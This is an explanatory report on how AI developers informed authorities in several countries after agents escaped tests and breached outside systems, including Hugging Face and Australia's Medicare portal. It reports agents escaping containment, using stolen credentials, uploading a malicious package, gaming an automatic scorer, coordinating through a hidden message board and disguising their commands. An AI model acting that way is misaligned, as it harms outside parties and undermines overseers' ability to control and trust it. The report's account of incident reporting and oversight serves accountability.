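# How AI developers deal with authorities in different countries after an AI agent incident

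## What is an AI agent incident, and which authorities may need to know?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as browsing the web, running code or using accounts, to complete a task. An agent incident is an event in which an agent does something its developer or user did not authorise, and which affects or could have affected someone else. During 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered computer systems without the owners' permission. These four are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the systems belonged to governments. OpenAI's agents reached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that they also reached data held by the US Census Bureau and the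 Securities and Exchange Commission. The developers had to decide which public authorities to tell, in which countries, how soon and in how much detail, often without a law that clearly answered these questions.

### What counts as an incident

The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* distinguishes chatbots, which mostly answer questions, from agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. A chatbot's bad answer does damage only once somebody acts on it, while an agent's errors can affect the computers of people who have never used the product. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which compares official definitions and collects the views of 23 experts, finds that the difference between an AI system and an AI agent is small but important for reporting security incidents. According to the paper, no reporting standard for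 the security of agents exists yet.

Definitions of an incident differ mainly in how they treat harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) counts events that involve the use of agents and directly or indirectly cause harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that separates AI incidents, where harm has happened, from AI hazards, where harm is plausible but has not happened. The monitor lists OpenAI's warning about its own coming models as a hazard (*OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a scheme for cataloguing agent failures, records harm as real only when a real party experienced it, so a demonstration on a live system does not qualify by itself.

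METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, instead identifies incidents by the agent's conduct. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and grades each by how far the agent overstepped its task and how far it concealed what it had done.

The choice of definition matters because two of the best-known cases of 2026 did little measurable damage. In the Medicare case, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual's records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, yet the prime minister still conveyed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive. The other case involved DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the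 episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. A definition that requires serious harm would probably exclude both cases. The wider definition, which includes events that could have affected someone, is better for deciding whom to tell.

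### Three ways an incident can happen

A person may misuse an agent. CERT-In, India's national cyber security agency, found a campaign in which financially motivated attackers used ready-made agent tools against Indian companies. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that the time from entry to impact fell from days to a few hours. In such cases, as in ordinary cybercrime, the attacker hides and the victim reports the attack. The developer of the underlying model may be a useful witness if anyone can identify the model.

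An agent in public use can also cause harm without anyone intending it. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a released model that deleted users' files and entire operational databases without their consent. The people harmed were customers, who could see what they had lost and knew which product they were using.

The incidents that have most occupied governments in 2026 came from a developer's internal tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the one that drew the most attention. In July, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicines, a task that did not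 involve hacking.

A contractor may be running the test. Irregular, an Israeli security company, oversaw tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google hacked outside systems, according to Mint's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Google's involvement became public later than the others'; Willison (2026) dates it to May. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames a configuration error and denies that the models subverted any safeguard. If he is right, much of the fault lies with the people who set up the tests rather than with the models, but the owners of the hacked systems have the same intrusion to deal with either way.

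The victim of an incident may not be able to tell at first whether someone misused the agent or it escaped from a test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, but the public did not learn until 21 July that the agent was OpenAI's.

The table lists the main incidents of 2026 in roughly the order they happened. "By" marks the latest possible month for an incident when the sources give no more precise date.

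| Developer | Who was affected | When it happened | When it became public | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | DSEwiki, Germany | Spring | 4 September | SiliconANGLE; CNA |
| Anthropic | Three outside organisations | From April | Late July | SmarterX; Martin |
| Google | Three companies | May | After early August | Willison |
| OpenAI | Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | Late September | Information Age; ITPro |
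| OpenAI | Hugging Face and a customer of Modal Labs | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | WDEZ; Arnold and Llerena |
| OpenAI | Users of GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | By 12 July | OECD |
| Meta | An outside company | By August | Early August | Martin |
| OpenAI | US government websites | By September | Late September | DiMolfetta |
| Unnamed developers | Several Indian organisations | By October | 15 October | Aryan |

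### Why internal tests strain reporting rules

Lawmakers have written AI transparency rules largely with released models in mind. A model in an internal test may be unreleased and more capable than anything on sale, and it may lack a product's safeguards because the developer wants to find out what it can do. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should therefore give governments a view of non-public models too. They say the July breach arguably falls outside the reporting duties in American state laws. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events.

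The developer may also hold the only full record. Public accounts of an incident usually lack the agent's chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces as it works) and its browser history. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that investigators have access to activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. Companies have published little of this information. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, examined 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. Only 24% of them came with a full account of the root cause and 12% with the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

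A developer can hold records of an incident long before anyone reads them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it internally by 12 August, nearly two months after the event. Anthropic found its three incidents by going back over more than 140,000 test runs, according to SmarterX. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer may have an incentive not to search its old logs. Manifold's median of 70 days from an agent's first action to disclosure combines the time a company took to notice the incident with the time it then took to disclose it, and a regulator would judge these two delays very differently.

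Victims also can't be relied on to report these incidents. None of the Indian organisations whose live systems the agents reached had noticed, and neither had the breached organisations in Anthropic's three cases. Breach reporting usually depends on the organisation that suffered the intrusion finding it and telling the authorities. Indian organisations, for example, must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. Such a rule has no effect until somebody notices the incident, and in these cases the developer noticed first. Hugging Face, however, detected the intruder itself.

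When a contractor is involved, another company holds some of the information about the incident. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular declined in August to say whether the same flaw had affected any of its other clients. METR cautions that its catalogue relies mostly on public reporting, and that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

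### Notification, report, briefing, disclosure

Developers can tell people about an incident in several ways, which public debate often confuses. A notification is the first message to an affected organisation or authority that something has happened. It should be sent quickly and can be incomplete. For example, OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in an email that described the weakness, summarised what the model had read and offered more information.

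An incident report is a formal account that a developer files with an authority under a law or a code. The law or code sets who must file, the deadline and the required contents, and a late or false report can bring a penalty. Arnold and Llerena observe that existing incident reporting laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They suggest a simple notice at once and a thorough report later when a rapid full report would interfere with containing the problem.

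A confidential briefing has no fixed form. The developer's staff explain the incident to officials, answer questions and hand over evidence that would be risky to publish, such as details of a security hole that other attackers could still use. OpenAI offered Services Australia's security teams such a briefing in the same email. But outsiders cannot check a briefing, and officials without legal powers depend on what the company chooses to share.

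Public disclosure is separate from reporting to authorities. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend, together with six reports. About ten days earlier, it had said it was also working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The two activities can conflict. Australian government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready to, and a public post about an unrepaired weakness can help the next attacker. A blog post also does not replace a legally required report, which may itself never be made public.

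### Which authorities, and what they can do

An affected public agency needs to know what the AI agent accessed or changed and whether the same means of access still works. The agency can block that access, preserve its own logs and alert the rest of government, but it usually has no power over the developer.

A cyber security agency tries to protect everyone who has the same weakness as the victim. CERT-In's advisory of 15 October told Indian organisations to find and replace exposed credentials. It also asked AI developers to notify CERT-In and any affected organisation promptly if an agent touches a real system. It did not name the AI companies or the victims. Because these agencies can coordinate the repair and warn others quickly, they are the natural authorities to contact first while the technical danger continues.

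Privacy regulators focus more narrowly on whether the agent read or copied personal data, whose data it was, and how well the holder had protected it. In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026). The business records that agents read in India also contained personal information, so the same questions arise there.

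Police want evidence of a crime and of who committed it. In the Hugging Face case, the FBI knew of the intrusion before OpenAI had detected it, according to a factbox carried by WDEZ. An Australian taskforce considered whether to refer the Medicare incident to the police. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but it is much less clear whether anyone commits that offence when an agent does something its developer never asked for. A developer that writes to the police may also be giving them evidence against itself.

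An AI regulator is concerned with the model and the company's safety practices. In the European Union, this regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Arnold and Llerena list what a government would want to learn about the July breach, and a regulator would probably begin with similar questions: how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how the models differed from public ones, how long detection took, whether there were earlier warnings, and what safeguards the company would add before resuming. A regulator can demand such answers or penalise a company that breaks the rules.

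A general law enforcer may act where no specialised regulator has. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November under consumer protection and public nuisance law, seeking a court order and payment. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has yet tested the claims, but the figure suggests that an official inquiry may reveal more than voluntary disclosure does.

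A parliament wants to find out who knew what and when, including within its own government. It can question ministers, obtain documents and change the law. Almost 100 pages of Australian emails and text messages about the Medicare incident became public in November because a senator asked for them.

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced models. It generally has no power to penalise anyone, but it can advise the authorities that do. It wants enough technical detail to judge what the behaviour shows about the model. The institute may also have been running the test in which the incident happened. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has an entry on Anthropic and OpenAI agents that reportedly took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cyber security evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute.

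A message to one of these bodies does not necessarily reach the others. The prime minister's office, national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Sharing between countries is more limited. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with authorities in other countries, but only under confidentiality agreements, so a developer cannot assume that a report in Brussels will reach authorities in Washington or Canberra.

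## How did developers tell authorities about agents that escaped their tests?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed the European Commission about agents that had broken into other companies' systems, and did so before telling the public. Neither company mentioned the briefings in its announcement; Commission officials revealed them at the end of the month. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents in August and September, after journalists had reported them. It is unknown whether Meta or Google told an authority first.

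### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped ExploitGym, a test that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test with some of the safeguards used in its public products switched off. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, OpenAI reported that the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in internal software, found exposed login credentials and used them to get into Hugging Face.

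Published accounts start the incident on different days because they count from different events:

- On 26 June, agents took administrator control of an internal OpenAI software store. OpenAI later chose this date as the start of the period that outside investigators could examine, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
- On 7 July, OpenAI launched the test runs that led to the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this as the start of the outside investigation, and nearly all the records that the investigators read do date from 7 July or later.
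- On 8 July, agents in those runs reached the public internet. OpenAI begins its summary of the incident here.
- On 9 July, at 02:28 UTC, the attack record that Hugging Face later reconstructed begins.
- On 11 July, agents first compromised the systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

Hugging Face's record of the incident starts on 9 July, before the agents had entered its own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agents first worked their way through other parties' infrastructure to reach a launchpad. By Hugging Face's count, they then spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July for the breach itself. An authority that wants to know when OpenAI lost control of the test should start from 8 July at the latest.

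Agents had also used Hugging Face users' accounts without authorisation in May, about two months before anyone outside OpenAI heard of the problem. On 13 May an agent in a separate training run used one user's exposed credential to look for a file, and on 26 May agents used several such credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected with the July breach.

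Hugging Face was the first to go public. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it disclosed the incident at most three days after detecting it. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. The first authorities to learn of the incident therefore heard about it from the victim, which did not yet know which model the attacker was using and so probably told them nothing about OpenAI.

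OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on a conference talk, but OpenAI's written report puts it on the day after Hugging Face's post. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in its research systems. They saw no link with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection and contacted it so that it could replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced while responding to its own breach. OpenAI published on 21 July.

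OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July post that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true but incomplete. The August report shows that the alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI, and that the company identified its part in the breach only by comparing information with the victim.

The August report also describes chances to act sooner. After a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software store offline. It reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals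 could have triggered an earlier response. The Hugging Face breach had not happened in June, so nobody could have reported it then, but the episode shows that the timing of a report depends heavily on what a company must be aware of before it has to report. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection, which was nine days after the agents first got in and more than three weeks after the first alert about the tests.

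### The private briefing in Brussels

On Friday 31 July, a Commission official told reporters, "We have been informed by the two providers of incidents bilaterally before they ..." The Indian Express reported. The official expected more information from both companies and left open a more formal follow-up. TVN24's Polish report, *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, carries the same remarks.

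The officials gave no dates for the briefings, but according to the companies' timelines, OpenAI first found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and published on 21 July. If the official was right, OpenAI must have briefed the Commission in the short time between, at about the same time as it told Hugging Face, and can only have given preliminary information.

That is an inference from one unnamed official's remark, and the briefing's contents are not public. The remark does show that OpenAI had a contact at the Commission it could reach within a day or so, and that it chose to use this contact before the Commission's supervisory powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the Commission later asked both companies for detailed information because it found their voluntary accounts insufficient.

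OpenAI's first announcement was soon out of date. On 28 July, the company added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. It also explained that the unreleased model in the test, which the first post had called only a "pre-release model", was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI said in the same update that it had found no other activity of similar severity so far, but as its review continued, it discovered the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been communicating with one another through an internal message board. The long technical report followed three weeks later.

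### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April.

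On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular, the contractor whose test environment had been open to the internet by mistake, and tried to notify the three affected organisations. It had reached two of them and was still trying to contact the third when it published on Thursday 30 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discovered the breaches until the week of publication, but according to Anthropic's dates, it discovered them the week before. A spokesperson declined to name the companies, so outsiders can't ask them when they heard from Anthropic or what they learned.

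People outside the three organisations that Anthropic counts as affected might also have wanted to know. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, which is among the three organisations. Anthropic also notified PyPI and gave it the technical details. Anthropic's post does not mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems. The owners may be impossible to identify, or the systems may be automated scanners that suffered no harm. But a cyber security agency could have helped to find and warn the owners, and Anthropic does not mention asking one.

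In another incident, the agents obtained, among other things, credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had identified. The post does not describe what the rows contained, which is the first thing a privacy regulator would ask.

According to the official, the Commission heard about this before 30 July. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on 23 July, so the briefing took place between those dates. It is unclear whether the Commission heard before or after the companies that Claude had hacked.

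Anthropic published its incidents six days after identifying them, and OpenAI published one day after linking itself to the Hugging Face breach. But it was easier for OpenAI to publish quickly, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and the two companies were already in contact. Anthropic had to find and contact three organisations that had not noticed the incidents, and publishing before they could repair their systems might have exposed them to other attackers.

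### Meta and Google

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who said that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company during a test with Irregular. One of them said that the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident. Fortune (2026) dates the original story to Thursday 6 August, but Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation on Wednesday 5 August, so the earlier date is safer.

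In its statement, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet", as quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta acknowledged that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company, which it did not name. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, told National Public Radio listeners that the statement was very brief and vague. The reported changes to the victim's systems matter because a company has to check whether it can still trust systems that someone has altered, whereas it would need to change its passwords if someone had only read its data.

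Willison noted that Google confirmed the May hacks by its models, which also happened in an Irregular test, on a Friday in September. At least three months therefore passed before the public confirmation. It is not known when Google or the three companies learned of the incident.

By late July, Irregular knew that its environment had let Anthropic's models onto the internet, because Anthropic had told it and the two companies were investigating together. In early August, Irregular stated that there were no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That statement may have accurately described its systems at the time, but the public could not have learned from it that a fourth developer's models had broken out through Irregular's tests in the spring.

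The table sets out the reporting dates for the four cases. "Discovery" means discovery by the developer.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Affected party told | Authority told | Public told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internet access from 8 July; breach 11–13 July | Alert 19 July; link to Hugging Face 20 July | 20 July | European Commission, probably 20 or 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
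| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation not yet reached by 30 July | European Commission, between 23 and 30 July | 30 July |
| Meta, one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google, three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

### American and British authorities

Neither OpenAI's post of 21 July nor Anthropic's of 30 July names an American or British authority that the company had briefed or mentions a report to the police. Such contact may still have taken place, since both posts also leave out the European Commission, which both companies had briefed. A company may have ordinary reasons to leave a confidential conversation out of a blog post, and the officials involved may prefer that it does.

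The documented contact on the American side came from Hugging Face, which went to law enforcement as the victim of a crime. This is probably how the FBI learned of the intrusion before OpenAI detected it. By 20 July, Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its investigation, so an investigator with that evidence could have identified OpenAI first.

Congress seems to have learned at least part of the story from the news. An August letter on the Meta incident from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cites the Reuters report as a source. It calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models, and describes "misconfigurations" with testing partners as unacceptable when the stakes are so high. Meta may have briefed a federal agency, but if it did, the information did not visibly reach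 the senator.

In Britain, an authority itself reported one incident. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI's 21 July post cites the institute's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach. The institute therefore knew the model well, but evaluating a model's abilities is different from being briefed on what it did in July.

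### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour at its offices. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

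With these records, METR and Redwood could check OpenAI's explanation from July, which was that its models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents were looking for a way to make a false solution pass. This would give a regulator a different concern from cheating on a single test, because a model that studies how to deceive the scorer is undermining the way its developer checks its work.

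The investigators also showed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway. OpenAI's first announcement included none of this and referred only to a combination of models.

In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they were running one command while they ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering its transcript afterwards, but they could not rule it out, because agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. A regulator that demands a developer's logs should therefore also ask for independent records, such as those of the victim or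 a cloud provider.

Under the agreement with OpenAI, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) did not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. OpenAI could remove any non-public information other than the investigation's general scope and terms, and it limited direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR states that, except where the investigators' report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

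METR discloses that it took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also writes that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. There were too many long transcripts to read in the time available, so the team delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and the investigators found errors when they spot-checked its work.

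A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI "taking full credit for having an independent investigation" on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US law gives the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The commenter seems right about what an authority needs but understates what the arrangement achieved. Three outsiders obtained a large body of raw evidence within weeks of the event and corrected the public understanding of it. An official could use their report to decide which records to request. A regulator would have to use its own powers to investigate the excluded subjects.

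OpenAI's own report was therefore the only source of answers to several of the questions Arnold and Llerena had raised in July, including how soon OpenAI told the people affected.

No comparable outside report accompanied Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts, and on 31 August it described that review as still planned. Its own interpretation changed in the meantime. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. A month later it wrote that they reflected a security failure and also two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way past evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Both accounts appear to have been honest when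 written. An authority that closed its file after the July briefing would have recorded the more reassuring account.

### How far the four cases can be generalised

These cases became public for reasons largely unrelated to their severity. Hugging Face caught the intruder, Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had made an announcement, and journalists learned of the other two from sources. A developer that has not searched its logs has nothing to announce, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that has had no incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation.

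Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's incidents all happened in tests with the contractor Irregular, so its mistakes could account for all three breakouts. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that each developer had poor containment, though each relied on Irregular without noticing the open connection. Semafor and Willison also list OpenAI among Irregular's affected clients. If they are right, they must mean an incident other than the Hugging Face breach, because that breach began in OpenAI's own test environment and involved a real escape.

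The dates also don't show which company reports best. Two briefings in Brussels, both within about ten days and shortly before new powers took effect, don't establish a habit. Meta and Google may have briefed the Commission or someone else just as promptly, since the cells in their rows are empty only because information is missing.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, are the only figure that resembles a rate. It covers cyber tests in which the model was told to break into something with the usual safeguards off. In the six runs, the model also had an internet connection that nobody knew was open. The rate can't be applied to customers' use of the same models or to another developer's tests, and even for Anthropic it counts only what the review found.

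## Why did Australia learn of the Medicare incident so late?

OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, Australian time. The Australian government first heard about it 83 days later, and the public 14 days after that. OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done for up to 54 of those 83 days. It then investigated for at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email.

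### From the intrusion to the announcement

Most of the dates come from emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age compiled a timeline from them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds the dates when Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details and when it alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for the government's cyber defence. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which also relays the Guardian's reporting, dates a meeting between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles.

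| Date in Australia | Event | Time since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | Agent enters the Medicare portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | At most 54 days |
| 1 September | Altman meets Marles | At least 20 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 9 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email | 35.5 hours |
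| 14 September | Staff begin to check the reported flaw | 3 days |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw; the agency alerts the Signals Directorate | 1 day |
| About 19 September | Prime minister's office, national cyber officials and AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 4 days |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details; officials hold a technical briefing with the company | 3 days |
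| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 2 days |

Many accounts date the intrusion to 18 June, because it was still 18 June in the United States. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days from that American date to the Australian date of the notification email.

The agent was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Albanese assumed that OpenAI had a commercial reason to ask. OpenAI said that it trains models on many such questions so that they learn to find and analyse published information, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of its explanation. Diário de Notícias' *OpenAI admite falha após IA aceder a plataformas do Governo australiano* reports that evaluators had removed the model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability, but that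 description fits the Hugging Face test better than this research task.

Neither side noticed the intrusion during the first 54 days. OpenAI began to search its old runs only after the Hugging Face breach, which it traced to its own agents on 20 July. This means nobody was looking for at least the first month, and OpenAI then took at most another 23 days to find the Medicare case.

Services Australia also had a chance to notice the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal kept refusing the agent's requests and that, in Albanese's words, the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Repeated refusals can leave a trace in a server's logs, but these raised no alarm. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that the government's inquiry would examine why its security agencies had missed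 the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion that Australia might not have discovered it without the company's email.

OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of the delay, about 30% of the 97 days between the intrusion and the announcement. During that time, OpenAI knew of a flaw that let a stranger run commands on a government server. The server's owner didn't know about the flaw, and another attacker could have found it.

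The government's 14-day delay probably did less harm. Services Australia was already repairing the portal by 14 September, and the portal held aggregate statistics, so the public had no passwords to change or accounts to watch. The delay did keep people from judging how OpenAI and their government had behaved.

### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI presented its message as a report of a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox for such reports, the same address an outside researcher would have used after finding the flaw. The people who read that inbox can get flaws repaired, and they got this one repaired.

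But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had used the flaw to enter a government system. An intrusion by a foreign company's software concerns ministers, police and the officials who coordinate cyber incidents, as well as the technicians who can close the flaw. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have contacted government officials directly. He said the company had treated the incident as a technical matter and that this had not been enough, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*.

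OpenAI had contacts in the Australian government. In December 2025, someone using an OpenAI email address sent a draft press release about a skills programme to a group of officials, at least one of them at the Treasury, according to emails released by Australia's industry department (DISR, 2026). The company's policy staff could have asked those officials whom to call about a security incident.

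Altman also had an opportunity to raise the matter in person when he met Marles, then acting prime minister, on 1 September. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the intrusion for at least 20 days. Marles said Altman did not mention it. It is unclear whether Altman knew. If the security team was handling the case as a technical matter, the news may not have reached him, and the fault would then lie in how OpenAI passes information upwards.

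The email arrived early on a Thursday morning, and Services Australia's staff found it 35 and a half hours later, on Friday afternoon. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so Thursday's check either missed the email or did not take place. After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Analysts worked on it overnight, and on Tuesday the cyber security team confirmed the flaw with help from its penetration testers, who attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses.

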